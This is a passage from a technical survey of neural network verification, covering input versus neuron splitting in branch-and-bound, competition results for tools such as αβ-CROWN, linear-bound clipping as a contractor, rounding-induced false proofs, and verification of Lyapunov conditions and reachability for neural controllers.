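| $h_1$ inactive | 2 | discard |
| $h_1$ active | 3 | split $h_2$ |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ inactive | 2 | discard |
| $h_1$ active, $h_2$ active | 2 | discard |

The case with $h_1$ inactive needs no further split, so the search ends with three subproblems instead of four. In a large network, discarding a case early can rule out an enormous number of combinations.

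### Choosing the neuron

The order of the splits matters, because some neurons loosen the output bound far more than others. BaBSR, a method that Bunel and colleagues introduced, gives each unstable neuron a score that estimates how much a split would improve the bound. One part of the score is the largest gap between the ReLU and its upper line, multiplied by the neuron's coefficient in the output bound:

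$$\frac{u\,|l|}{u-l} \cdot |\text{coefficient}|$$

This part counts only if the bound uses the upper line. Another part estimates the effect of the neuron's bias.

For example, the gap contributes 0.5 to the score of a neuron with input range $[-1,1]$ and coefficient 1. It contributes only about 0.2 for a neuron with range $[-0.1,5]$ and coefficient 2, because that neuron is almost always active and its upper line lies close to the curve. One backward pass through the network gives the scores for all neurons.

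The score assumes that splitting one neuron leaves the others unchanged. This is wrong when several neurons in a layer receive nearly the same weighted sum, because fixing one of them also narrows the ranges of the rest.

### Input splitting and neuron splitting in tests

Bunel and colleagues tested both kinds of splitting on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs. With comparable bounds, a method that bisected the longest side of the input box and one that split the first unstable ReLU solved similar shares of the 188 properties. Choosing which input to split more carefully helped much more, cutting the number of subproblems about tenfold. The resulting method, BaBSB, solved 98.4% of the properties within an hour.

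Reluplex, which splits neurons, solved 79.3% in two hours. That gap is weak evidence about neuron splitting itself, because Reluplex also used looser bounds and a different, probably slower, linear program solver.

The results were different for two convolutional MNIST networks with 784 inputs, one with 1,226 ReLUs and the other with 4,804. The first round used only properties that a mixed-integer solver could solve within 100 seconds, and each method had the same time limit. A mixed-integer solver also splits neurons, because it represents each ReLU's phase by a variable that must be 0 or 1. BaBSB solved some of these properties but did much worse than the mixed-integer solver, while BaBSR did about as well as the mixed-integer solver. On the complete test sets, BaBSR later had the best results overall, although the mixed-integer solver was slightly ahead on the hardest properties of the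 smaller network.

However, neuron splitting alone wasn't enough. Four other methods that split neurons, including Reluplex and Planet, solved no properties in the first round. One of them computed the tightest bounds, but it had to solve linear programs for the hidden neurons in every subproblem and ran out of time.

BaBSB had the same disadvantage. For each decision, it also computed trial bounds for both halves of every possible input split, or 1,568 bounds with 784 inputs. BaBSR used bounds for the hidden neurons that took much less computation. The experiment therefore shows that BaBSR works better on these networks, but not how much of the improvement comes from splitting neurons instead of inputs.

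More inputs also made verification harder for methods that split neurons. Bunel and colleagues varied the number of inputs from 5 to 784 in a set of small networks, and almost all methods took longer as the number grew. This is probably because each additional uncertain input widens the ranges of the neurons it feeds, so more of them become unstable. They tested only 27 networks and warn against generalising from them.

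### Why few inputs can favour input splitting

Bisecting all five inputs of an ACAS Xu network once gives 32 boxes. In each box, the input range of every first-layer neuron is half as wide and the ranges in later layers also shrink, so a single input split can stabilise neurons throughout the network. Fixing the phase of one neuron directly tightens the bounds in later layers but may do little for earlier ones.

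With about a million subproblems, a verifier can bisect each of the five inputs four times, making the boxes 16 times narrower along each input. The same number of subproblems covers every combination of phases for only 20 of the 300 neurons. With 784 inputs, a million boxes allow only 20 bisections, so at least 764 inputs keep their full range.

Input splitting also has practical advantages. Every subproblem is still a box, so any bounding method can handle it, and no subproblem is empty.

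But input splitting isn't always better when a network has few inputs. Bunel and colleagues also built 81 test problems with 5 to 25 inputs in which the neurons of each layer were highly correlated. The two methods that split inputs did worst on these problems. When many neurons switch at nearly the same place, fixing one of them determines most of the others, while a cut parallel to the sides of the box may miss that place.

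### Choosing the input and the direction of the cut

Bisecting the widest input ignores how much each input affects the output. ReluVal instead estimates each input's effect from the gradient. Bunel and colleagues describe another method that measures how much changing the input box affects the bounds of the unstable neurons.

A strong influence on the output doesn't always mean that a split will help. Consider

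$$f(x_1,x_2) = 10x_1 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) - \tfrac12 x_2$$

with both inputs in $[-1,1]$. The true minimum is −10, but a lower line of slope 0 or 1 for the ReLU gives a bound of −10.5. By its gradient, $x_1$ is far more influential. But $f$ is linear in $x_1$, so after bisecting it the lower half still has the bound −10.5. Bisecting $x_2$ at zero makes the ReLU linear on both sides and gives the exact minimum. BaBSB makes the right choice here because it compares the bounds that each split would produce and picks the input whose worse half has the better bound.

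A verifier can also cut the region along any hyperplane, even one that isn't parallel to a side of the box and doesn't match a neuron's switching point. In the example with the sum of $n$ inputs, a single cut where the sum is zero replaces $2^n$ boxes. For a deeper neuron, a useful cut is the hyperplane where the neuron's linear lower bound equals zero. The neuron is certainly active on the side where the bound is positive, even though its true switching surface may bend.

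Slanted cuts require more work per subproblem because the region is no longer a box, and the verifier must track a constraint for every cut. It must also choose a direction with $n$ coefficients, whereas ordinary input splitting only picks one of $n$ inputs.

### Smooth activations

Splitting a tanh neuron doesn't make it linear, because the curve still bends on both sides of the split. Each further split narrows the gap between the neuron's upper and lower linear bounds but never closes it. The verifier may have to split the same neuron many times, so the limit of $2^N$ subproblems no longer applies.

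The case for neuron splitting is weaker when a tanh network has few inputs. With six inputs and 300 neurons, halving every input gives 64 boxes and roughly halves the range of every neuron. To halve all those ranges directly, the verifier may have to check up to $2^{300}$ combinations, though many would be impossible. Neuron splitting can still be the better choice if a few neurons cause most of the error, or if there are too many inputs to split.

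*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents GenBaB, a neuron-splitting method for smooth activations and operations such as multiplication. GenBaB is now part of αβ-CROWN.

GenBaB chooses the split point that minimises the total area between the upper and lower lines on both sides. Suppose a tanh neuron has the input range $[0,4]$, and we use the secant as the lower line and the tangent at the midpoint as the upper line:

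| Split point | Area between the lines |
|---|---|
| no split | 1.86 |
| 2 (middle) | 0.59 |
| 1.3 | 0.34 |

The best point is near 1.3, because the curve bends most at the lower end of the range and is nearly flat beyond 2. GenBaB calculates such points in advance for many ranges and stores them in a table. This took 49 seconds to about 13 minutes per model in the tests, and the verifier can reuse the table for every property of that model.

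To choose a neuron, GenBaB estimates the output bound that each possible split would produce. Recomputing the whole bound for every split would take too long, so GenBaB updates only the relaxations directly after the neuron, then inserts a stored linear formula that bounds the neuron in terms of the network's inputs. BaBSR's simpler estimate drops the linear term instead.

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on CIFAR-10 networks, allowing each pixel to change by up to 1/255. They kept only images that CROWN couldn't verify and for which an attack found no counterexample. The table compares GenBaB with αβ-CROWN without splitting, using 100 such images per network. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU.

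| Activation | Layers × neurons | Verified without splitting | Verified with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 4 × 100 | 28 | 58 |
| Tanh | 4 × 100 | 25 | 49 |
| Tanh | 6 × 100 | 6 | 10 |
| Sine | 4 × 100 | 4 | 60 |
| GELU | 4 × 100 | 44 | 82 |
| GELU | 4 × 500 | 27 | 39 |

Most of the improvement on the sine network comes from choosing the right neurons. When the verifier chose neurons with a version of BaBSR's score and split each one's range in the middle, it proved nine images. The new way of choosing neurons raised this to 56, and better split points added four more.

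GenBaB helped less on four tanh networks for MNIST, where it verified zero to six more of the first 100 test images. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose on the networks where splitting helped least, possibly because those networks had not been trained for robustness. Splitting individual neurons can't easily make up for very loose bounds throughout a network.

The GenBaB experiments also included vision transformers, image classifiers that combine ReLUs with multiplication, division and exponentials. On the model with the largest gain, GenBaB increased the number of verified images from 3 to 72, out of 92 that might be robust. But splitting only the ReLUs verified 70, so splitting the other operations added two images.

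### Which networks verifiers can handle

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven tools on a wide range of problems. The leading tools combine linear bounds with splitting and run on graphics processors. This table gives results for αβ-CROWN, which won the competition. "Solved" includes proofs and counterexamples.

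| Problem set | Inputs | Parameters | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 of 12 |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| 3-SAT puzzles encoded as networks | 2–100 | 100–35,000 | 100 of 100 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 of 62 |
| Malware detection | about 4,000 | 102,000–1.5 million | 150 of 150 |
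| Indoor object recognition | 5,376 | 466,000–7.4 million | 99 of 100 |
| Image classifiers with seven layers of 250 neurons | 784 or 3,072 | 575,000 or 1.1 million | 153 of 180 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 2.5–3.8 million | 129 of 200 |

VNN-COMP scheduled its next edition for July 2026, so better results may exist by now.

Some ACAS Xu properties originally took days to verify, and some runs never finished. In 2025, three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds for each.

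The number of inputs alone doesn't determine how hard a problem is. The object recognition networks have more inputs than the CIFAR-100 networks, but their properties concern camera movements as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The pixel ranges are therefore probably narrow, so few neurons should be unstable. The CIFAR-100 set is harder partly because its designers removed images that CROWN could verify without splitting.

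The control problems have few inputs, but their properties cover the whole range of states instead of a small box around one point. αβ-CROWN was the only tool to solve all 12 without a wrong answer. NeuralSAT, second in the competition, solved 10, and PyRAT, third, solved 8. These networks are also much smaller than the image classifiers, so the results don't show that verifiers can cover the full input range of a large network.

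The 3-SAT networks use a construction similar to the one in the hardness proof. Bisecting each of 100 inputs once would give about $10^{30}$ boxes, yet three tools solved every instance. This is consistent with the worst-case results, because randomly generated 3-SAT problems of this size can be much easier than the hardest ones. PyRAT proved only nine of the 50 properties in this set that hold, so the search method matters.

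On CIFAR-100, the verifier NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 properties, far more than αβ-CROWN. But αβ-CROWN found counterexamples to 29 of the 200, so the two verifiers contradict each other on at least 19. NNV relies partly on a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed for small rounding differences in counterexamples, they counted 19 of NNV's results in the competition as incorrect.

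The tools differ in what they split. PyRAT splits inputs on smaller problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA splits both at the same time. αβ-CROWN lets the user choose, for example, input splitting for a small controller and neuron splitting for an image classifier.

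## Linear bounds inside interval solvers, and what measurements show

A linear bound that is too loose to prove a property on a whole box may still prove it on part of the box. An interval solver can then cut that part off and continue with the rest, so the linear bound acts as a contractor.

### From a bound to a contractor

Suppose the property is that $f$ stays positive on $[0,1]^2$, and linear bound propagation has shown that

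$$f(x_1,x_2) \;\ge\; 2x_1 + x_2 - 1$$

At the corner $(0,0)$ the right-hand side is −1, so the bound doesn't prove the property. But any violation must have $f \le 0$, and therefore $2x_1 + x_2 \le 1$. Since $x_2$ is at least 0, $x_1$ can be at most 0.5. The solver can therefore discard the half of the box where $x_1 > 0.5$ without evaluating the network again.

The same reasoning works for any linear lower bound. Let its coefficients be $a_i$, let the box have side lengths $w_i$, and let the bound's lowest value on the box be $-s$, so that $s$ is the amount by which it misses a proof. Moving input $i$ away from the lowest corner raises the bound by $|a_i|$ per unit. Once the bound has risen by $s$, no violation is possible. The share of input $i$'s range that remains is therefore

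$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{s}{|a_i|\,w_i}\right)$$

In the example, $s = 1$, which leaves half the range of $x_1$ and all of $x_2$. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) calls this "relaxed clipping" and proves that no smaller box contains every point that satisfies the constraint. The number of arithmetic operations grows linearly with the number of inputs.

The forward-backward contractor loses precision when an input occurs many times. Each input occurs only once in a linear bound, so the only error left is that of the bound itself. In the four-layer rotation network, forward-backward contraction removed no part of the input box when the solver had to rule out a first output of 1.5 or more. The linear bound for that output is exactly $x_1$, which never exceeds 1, so the solver can discard the whole box at once.

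The linear contractor also makes it easier to prove that $\tanh(2x) - \tanh(x)$ stays below 0.4 on $[0,1]$. With the tangent at the midpoint, the linear upper bound is $0.3416 + 0.0784x$. A violation requires this bound to be at least 0.4, so $x$ must be at least 0.745, which removes about three quarters of the box. On the remaining piece, a new linear bound gives at most 0.279, which completes the proof in two evaluations. Linear bounds with bisection take three, and intervals with bisection take fifteen. Forward-backward contraction also solved this problem without bisection, but it failed when we gave every neuron an identical copy. The linear contractor still works with the copies because the lines for each pair add up to the line for the original neuron.

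### Linear constraints from derivatives, and several at once

A solver can also get linear bounds from the derivative. If interval arithmetic shows that the slope of a function lies between two numbers, the function must stay between two lines through any point where its value is known. For $\tanh(2x) - \tanh(x)$ on $[0,1]$, the slope lies in $[-0.859, 1.580]$. The function is 0 at $x = 0$, so it is at most $1.580x$, and a violation requires $x \ge 0.253$. The function is 0.202 at $x = 1$, and the same argument from that end gives $x \le 0.770$. Combining these limits with the bound from the tangent and secant leaves only $[0.745, 0.770]$.

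In a deep network with many unstable neurons, the slope intervals are loose because interval arithmetic adds the slopes along all paths without letting uncertain terms cancel. Linear bound propagation or affine arithmetic usually gives better constraints for such networks.

A solver can also have several linear constraints on the same box. For example, a point violates a Lyapunov condition only if it lies in the region under study and $V$ fails to decrease there, and each requirement gives a constraint. Applying the constraints one at a time can give looser bounds than combining them. Suppose $x_1 + x_2 \le 2$ and $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$ on $[0,3]^2$. Clipping with either constraint, in any order and any number of times, never lowers the upper bound on $x_1$ below 2. Adding the two inequalities gives $2x_1 \le 2$, so $x_1$ is at most 1.

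A polytope contractor finds such combinations by linear programming. For each box, it minimises and maximises every input subject to all the constraints, which takes two linear programs per input. This gives the smallest box for the given constraints, but the solver can often bound many more boxes in the time these programs take.

### Why contraction weakens with dimension

With more inputs, a linear constraint can exclude almost the whole box without shrinking any of its sides. Consider the constraint

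$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_d \;\le\; -t \qquad \text{on } [-1,1]^d$$

To find the largest possible $x_1$, we set all the other inputs to −1. This gives $x_1 \le d - 1 - t$, which is below 1 only if $t$ exceeds $d - 2$. At $t = d-2$ exactly, the contractor removes nothing, and the points that satisfy the constraint form a small simplex in one corner with a share of $1/d!$ of the box's volume:

| Inputs | Value of $t$ needed before any trimming | Share of the box that still satisfies the constraint |
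|---|---|---|
| 2 | above 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | above 1 | 1/6 |
| 6 | above 4 | 1/720 |
| 12 | above 10 | 1/479,001,600 |

With 12 inputs, the linear bound can prove the property on all but one part in 479 million of the box's volume, and the contractor still returns the whole box. The unproven region is a simplex that spans the full length of the box in every dimension, so no smaller box contains it.

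Contraction becomes very effective just beyond this point. At $t = 11$, each input must be at most 0, which halves all 12 sides and reduces the volume by a factor of 4,096. Above $t = 12$, no point satisfies the constraint. The useful range of $t$ is therefore narrow compared with the range of the sum, which runs from −12 to 12. In general, when all $d$ inputs contribute equally to the variation of the linear bound, trimming begins only when the bound falls short of a proof by less than $1/d$ of its total variation.

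Contraction stays useful in high dimensions if a few inputs dominate. Suppose a linear bound has 12 inputs of width 1, one with coefficient 10 and the others with 0.1, and falls short of a proof by 2. The contractor then removes 80% of the dominant input's range. If the same total variation were spread evenly, each input would contribute 0.925, and the contractor would remove nothing.

### Two ways to get more from the constraint

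One remedy is to bisect before clipping. On $[-1,1]^2$, the constraint $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$ trims nothing. If the solver first bisects $x_1$ and then applies the same constraint to both halves, the half with $x_1 \ge 0$ must have $x_2 \le 0$, which removes a quarter of the original box. Zhou and colleagues' verifier, Clip-and-Verify, works in this order, applying the constraint it has already computed for the parent box to both halves.

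The other remedy is to keep the linear constraint and use it when bounding the neurons, which Zhou and colleagues call "complete clipping". In the example with 12 inputs and $t = 10$, a neuron that receives $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$ is unstable on the box, because this value ranges from −2.5 to 1.5. But the ten other inputs add up to at least −10, so the constraint implies $x_1 + x_2 \le 0$. The neuron is therefore inactive wherever a violation is possible, even though the box has not shrunk.

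The verifier finds such bounds with a Lagrange multiplier, as αβ-CROWN does for neuron splits. For every $\beta \ge 0$, a violation must satisfy

$$x_1 + x_2 \;\le\; x_1 + x_2 - \beta\,(x_1 + \dots + x_{12} + 10)$$

The largest value of the right-hand side over the box is a valid bound, and at $\beta = 1$ it is 0. As $\beta$ grows, this value changes linearly except where the coefficient of some input changes sign. There is at most one such point per input, so the verifier can sort the points and pick the best $\beta$ exactly. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time with the others fixed. This may miss the best combination, but every result is a valid bound.

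In Zhou and colleagues' comparison with the commercial solver Gurobi, a round of this procedure took 0.0028 seconds on a graphics processor. Gurobi took 2.47 seconds even when limited to ten iterations per linear program, and the two methods had similar average errors.

### How many subproblems clipping saves

Zhou and colleagues built both kinds of clipping into αβ-CROWN and tested them on three competition problem sets that verifiers usually solve by input splitting. The table gives the number of subproblems and the total time for the instances verified:

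| Version | Control systems (lsnc) | Aircraft (ACAS Xu) | Computer systems (nn4sys) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 142.3 million, 115 s | 7.2 million, 281 s | 4.4 million, 1,581 s |
| Relaxed clipping | 92.4 million, 99 s | 3.1 million, 151 s | 2.7 million, 1,194 s |
| Relaxed clipping after splitting | 66.4 million, 98 s | 2.6 million, 150 s | 2.3 million, 1,166 s |
| Relaxed and complete clipping | 5.3 million, 84 s | 1.5 million, 169 s | 2.1 million, 2,846 s |

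All versions verified the same number of instances, except that those with clipping verified one more for ACAS Xu. The times in the first row appear to come from a competition report, so different hardware may explain part of the difference from the other rows. The subproblem counts are a better measure of clipping's effect.

On the control systems, complete clipping reduces the number of subproblems by 96%, but each remaining subproblem takes longer. It needs about a twelfth as many subproblems as relaxed clipping after splitting, but takes only 14% less time. On the computer systems, it barely reduces the number of subproblems and takes 2.4 times as long.

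On harder control problems, clipping determined whether the verifier finished within the time limit. One task involved a quadrotor drone moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables. Without clipping, αβ-CROWN did not finish within three days. With relaxed clipping, it took about 58 hours and 2.63 billion subproblems. Complete clipping reduced this to about 22 hours and 1.11 billion subproblems. On a version with a larger region, the verifier finished within the limit only with complete clipping, after 29 hours.

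Even a successful run can need billions of subproblems with only six inputs. The run with relaxed clipping examined about 2.6 billion, roughly the number of boxes in a uniform grid with 37 pieces per input.

Clipping also works with neuron splitting. If a branch requires a neuron's input to be at least 0, the linear upper bound on that input must also be at least 0, which gives a linear constraint on the network's inputs. Zhou and colleagues got smaller gains from complete clipping on image classifiers. It raised the number of verified properties from 119 to 126 out of 200 for CIFAR-100 and from 135 to 140 out of 200 for Tiny ImageNet. Cutting planes, which are extra constraints that exclude impossible combinations of neuron phases, gave totals of 121 and 138 without clipping, and 131 and 144 with it.

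### Rounding errors in fast verifiers

On a computer, a linear contractor has to round every cut outwards and account for rounding errors in the coefficients of the linear bound. Interval solvers routinely do this for their own operations, but according to *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, most fast neural network verifiers don't. That paper's solver, JET, rounds outwards even on graphics processors. It bisects only the network's inputs, always choosing the widest, and tests the midpoint of each box for a counterexample.

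The paper compares JET with four verifiers on nine of the competition networks that encode 3-SAT puzzles, with a limit of five minutes each. All of these verifiers except Marabou normally begin with an attack that looks for counterexamples, but the comparison ran without these attacks. JET, Marabou and NeuralSAT all found counterexamples for two of the small networks. αβ-CROWN reported false proofs for both on a CPU and for one of them on a GPU. The GPU version of PyRAT reported false proofs for both.

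PyRAT also has a version for ordinary processors that rounds outwards. It gave no wrong answers but solved only one of the nine problems, partly because switching the processor's rounding mode is slow. JET gave no wrong answers either, but solved only two problems, both by finding a counterexample. The experiment therefore doesn't show that JET can prove a true property of these networks within five minutes. The paper suggests that JET timed out because its interval bounds were loose and because it breaks each weighted sum into many constraints on three variables.

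The false proofs are serious errors whatever their cause, but the experiment doesn't show that rounding caused them. Rounding is a plausible explanation because the output of a network that encodes a logic puzzle may reach the threshold only at a few exact points, where a tiny error is enough to make the verifier miss a counterexample and report a proof. A programming error or inconsistent treatment of "less than" and "at most" could have the same effect. In the competition, αβ-CROWN solved all 100 of these problems correctly, but there it used attacks and a mixed-integer solver, and an attack that finds a counterexample first would hide such an error.

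The same paper argues that mixed-integer solvers aren't reliable either. It compares Gurobi's solution of a six-equation system with the guaranteed boxes that IBEX returned. Three of Gurobi's six values lie outside the boxes, so its solution isn't exact, but they miss by only about $3 \cdot 10^{-14}$ or less. An error that small would change a verdict only if the margin were about equally small, or if later calculations greatly magnified the error.

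### dReal and αβ-CROWN on Lyapunov conditions

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) give the most direct comparison between interval search and linear bounds on control problems in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They trained neural controllers together with neural Lyapunov functions for continuous-time systems. A verifier then had to prove that $V$ decreases along every trajectory in the band $c_1 \le V(x) \le c_2$, and that no trajectory leaves the input box.

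If both conditions hold, every trajectory that starts with $V \le c_2$ reaches the inner set $V \le c_1$ and stays there. The inner set replaces the excluded ball around the equilibrium. In the example systems with two or four inputs, the inner set took up less than 0.1% of the region's volume.

Li and colleagues give one example time per system:

| System | Inputs | dReal | αβ-CROWN | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
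| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.94 s | 9,966 |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.94 s | 434 |
| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.64 s | 406 |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.00 s | 120 |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 142 s | 3.67 s | 39 |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 114 s | 3.77 s | 30 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 4 | no result | 76,443 s | – |
| Planar quadrotor, thin band only | 6 | – | 209,504 s | – |

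The paper claims that αβ-CROWN is 40 to 10,000 times faster, but by its own table the range is about 30 to 10,000.

For the quadrotor, the band runs only from $V = 0.2$ to $V = 0.20001$. Proving that $V$ decreases there shows that trajectories can't leave the set $V \le 0.2$, but not that they converge to the equilibrium. Li and colleagues have no formal proof for a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables, and attacks still found violations of the Lyapunov condition after long training. However, all of the more than one million trajectories they simulated converged.

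### What the speedup measures

The two solvers differ in many ways besides how they bound a neuron. Only αβ-CROWN, for example, can run on graphics processors. Szász and Bánhelyi's times for a six-layer network, given earlier, imply that a graphics processor alone made bound propagation about 17 to 35 times faster. Hardware could therefore explain most of the smallest ratios in the table, but it is very unlikely to explain a factor of 10,000. Li and colleagues don't state the hardware or tolerance they used for dReal.

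The αβ-CROWN times for two inputs are also a poor measure of its search time. They all lie between 3 and 4 seconds, while the dReal times differ by a factor of 345. αβ-CROWN probably spends most of its time loading the model and preparing the computation. If so, the table understates how much faster it searches than dReal on these small problems, and the ratios depend mainly on how hard each problem is for dReal.

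dReal's tolerance probably matters less than one might expect. When dReal proves a property, it has to discard every box, and by the search loop described earlier, no box then reaches the stopping width. The tolerance matters for runs that end in "δ-sat". It might have been a factor for the pole on a cart, where dReal returned no answer.

dReal also gives a stronger guarantee than αβ-CROWN. It accounts for rounding, so its "unsat" is a mathematical proof if the program is correct. αβ-CROWN's result is a proof only if rounding errors are smaller than the remaining margin. This is likely in most boxes, but the solver doesn't check it. A fair comparison would either give αβ-CROWN outward rounding or confirm its final boxes with an interval solver.

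αβ-CROWN also had help that dReal lacked. Li and colleagues derived new linear bounds for the slopes of tanh and sigmoid, which the Lyapunov condition contains. They also changed the search so that it adjusts $c_1$ and $c_2$ as it runs. When it finds a counterexample near the edge of the band, it narrows the band to exclude that point. Boxes that it has already proved remain valid for the narrower band, so it never has to start again. The usual approach is to run the whole verification repeatedly with different values of $c_1$ and $c_2$.

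The comparison probably also included clipping. Its quadrotor time of 209,504 seconds is identical to the one Zhou and colleagues report for relaxed clipping, and their verifier ran out of time without clipping. Both papers come from the University of Illinois group that develops αβ-CROWN. The 10,000-fold speedup therefore can't be credited to linear bounds alone. Zhou and colleagues ran the same program with and without clipping, so their subproblem counts are stronger evidence about a single technique.

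### Products and dimension

Li and colleagues attribute the long running times with four or more inputs to multiplication. In continuous time, the rate at which $V$ changes along a trajectory is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial x_1} f_1(x) + \dots + \frac{\partial V}{\partial x_n} f_n(x)$$

where $f_i$ is the speed at which state variable $i$ changes. This quantity is called the Lie derivative. The slopes of $V$ are themselves products of weights and activation slopes, one for each layer. Each product adds its own relaxation error. With $n$ state variables, up to $n$ such errors add up in the last step alone, and the solver has to make the boxes smaller to compensate.

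Since these errors are second order, products needn't change the exponent in the box count's growth rate, but they raise the constant $K$. With $n$ inputs and second-order bounds, the basic count grows like $K^{n/2}$, so quadrupling $K$ multiplies the number of boxes by 16 for four inputs and by 64 for six. The discrete-time condition doesn't involve slopes of $V$, so it contains fewer products.

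The table therefore can't show how running time depends on dimension alone. The αβ-CROWN time rises by a factor of about 20,000 between the two-input systems and the pole on a cart, but the dynamics, the trained networks and the size of the region change too. It rises by a factor of only 2.7 from four to six inputs, but for the six-input quadrotor the verifier had to check only the thin band. That band is almost a five-dimensional surface, and the solver can discard most boxes away from it because their values of $V$ lie outside the band.

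A cleaner test would use one family of systems that can have any number of state variables, such as a chain of identical pendulums. It would keep the training method, the margin and the hardware the same, and record the number of boxes as well as the running time.

### Neural feedback systems

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), a more recent comparison by a different group, addresses a different problem for discrete-time systems with neural controllers. The verifier must show that, from a given set of initial states, the system reaches a goal within a fixed number of steps and avoids unsafe states on the way. This doesn't require a proof over the whole region of operation.

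CLIPPER, a verifier by Akinwande and colleagues that is unrelated to Clip-and-Verify, first encloses the possible states in a box after every time step, which causes the wrapping effect in its original form. If the boxes are too loose, it carries linear functions of the initial state through all the steps, which preserves dependencies between state variables. It bounds the controller and the physical system together, and can split neurons as well as the system's state at any time step.

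The table gives times in seconds for eight of the 12 benchmark problems. The verifier CORA uses zonotopes and related shapes. immrax bounds the physical system with interval methods. CROWN-Reach builds on αβ-CROWN but analyses the controller and the physical system separately.

| Problem | State variables | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | inconclusive |
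| Attitude control | 6 | 3.5 | inconclusive | 20.0 | 2.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 79.1 | 13.3 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 865.1 | 265.1 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 105.5 | 7.4 | inconclusive | inconclusive |
| Airplane (property is false) | 12 | 14.6 | inconclusive | 61.1 | inconclusive |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |
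| Quadrotor | 12 | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive | inconclusive |

Akinwande and colleagues count CLIPPER as solving 10 of the 12 problems, CORA eight, immrax seven and CROWN-Reach four. CLIPPER's 10 include four problems in which the property is false and the tools only had to compute the set of reachable states. CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold.

The number of state variables doesn't determine the running time here either. CLIPPER took half a second on a problem with six variables and over 14 minutes on one with four. It computed the reachable states of a 12-variable airplane in under 15 seconds, but this is much easier than proving a property over a full 12-dimensional region. No tool that supports the 12-variable quadrotor problem could solve it.

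Linear bounds alone don't guarantee success. CROWN-Reach uses them but solved fewer problems than immrax, which also produced the tightest result for the airplane. One likely reason is that CROWN-Reach loses the connection between the controller and the physical system when it passes results between them. But Akinwande and colleagues also had to convert both tools from continuous to discrete time, which may have disadvantaged either one.

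CLIPPER still reports each set of reachable states as a box. Akinwande and colleagues think this is why CORA was faster on the unicycle and navigation problems, where the set of states rotates as the vehicle turns. CORA's zonotopes can rotate with the set, while CLIPPER's boxes fit it more loosely, so CLIPPER has to split more to compensate. However, CORA failed on the airplane and attitude control problems, probably because its zonotopes require more computation as the number of variables grows.

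The unicycle also shows that a tighter bound isn't always worth the extra computing time. Its speed and heading enter through products such as $x_4 \cos x_3$. CLIPPER encloses each product between two linear functions in one step. Bounding the cosine and the multiplication separately, with αβ-CROWN's usual relaxations, gave a reachable set with less than a third of the volume but took seven times as long. The system has four state variables, so this difference in volume means the sides of CLIPPER's set are about 35% longer on average.

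Splitting intermediate states helped only moderately. With 96 subproblems each, it produced sets with 1.4 times less volume than splitting the initial states alone on the unicycle problem, and 1.7 times less on the attitude control problem. This corresponds to sides 8 to 9% shorter, for 15 to 25% more computing time.
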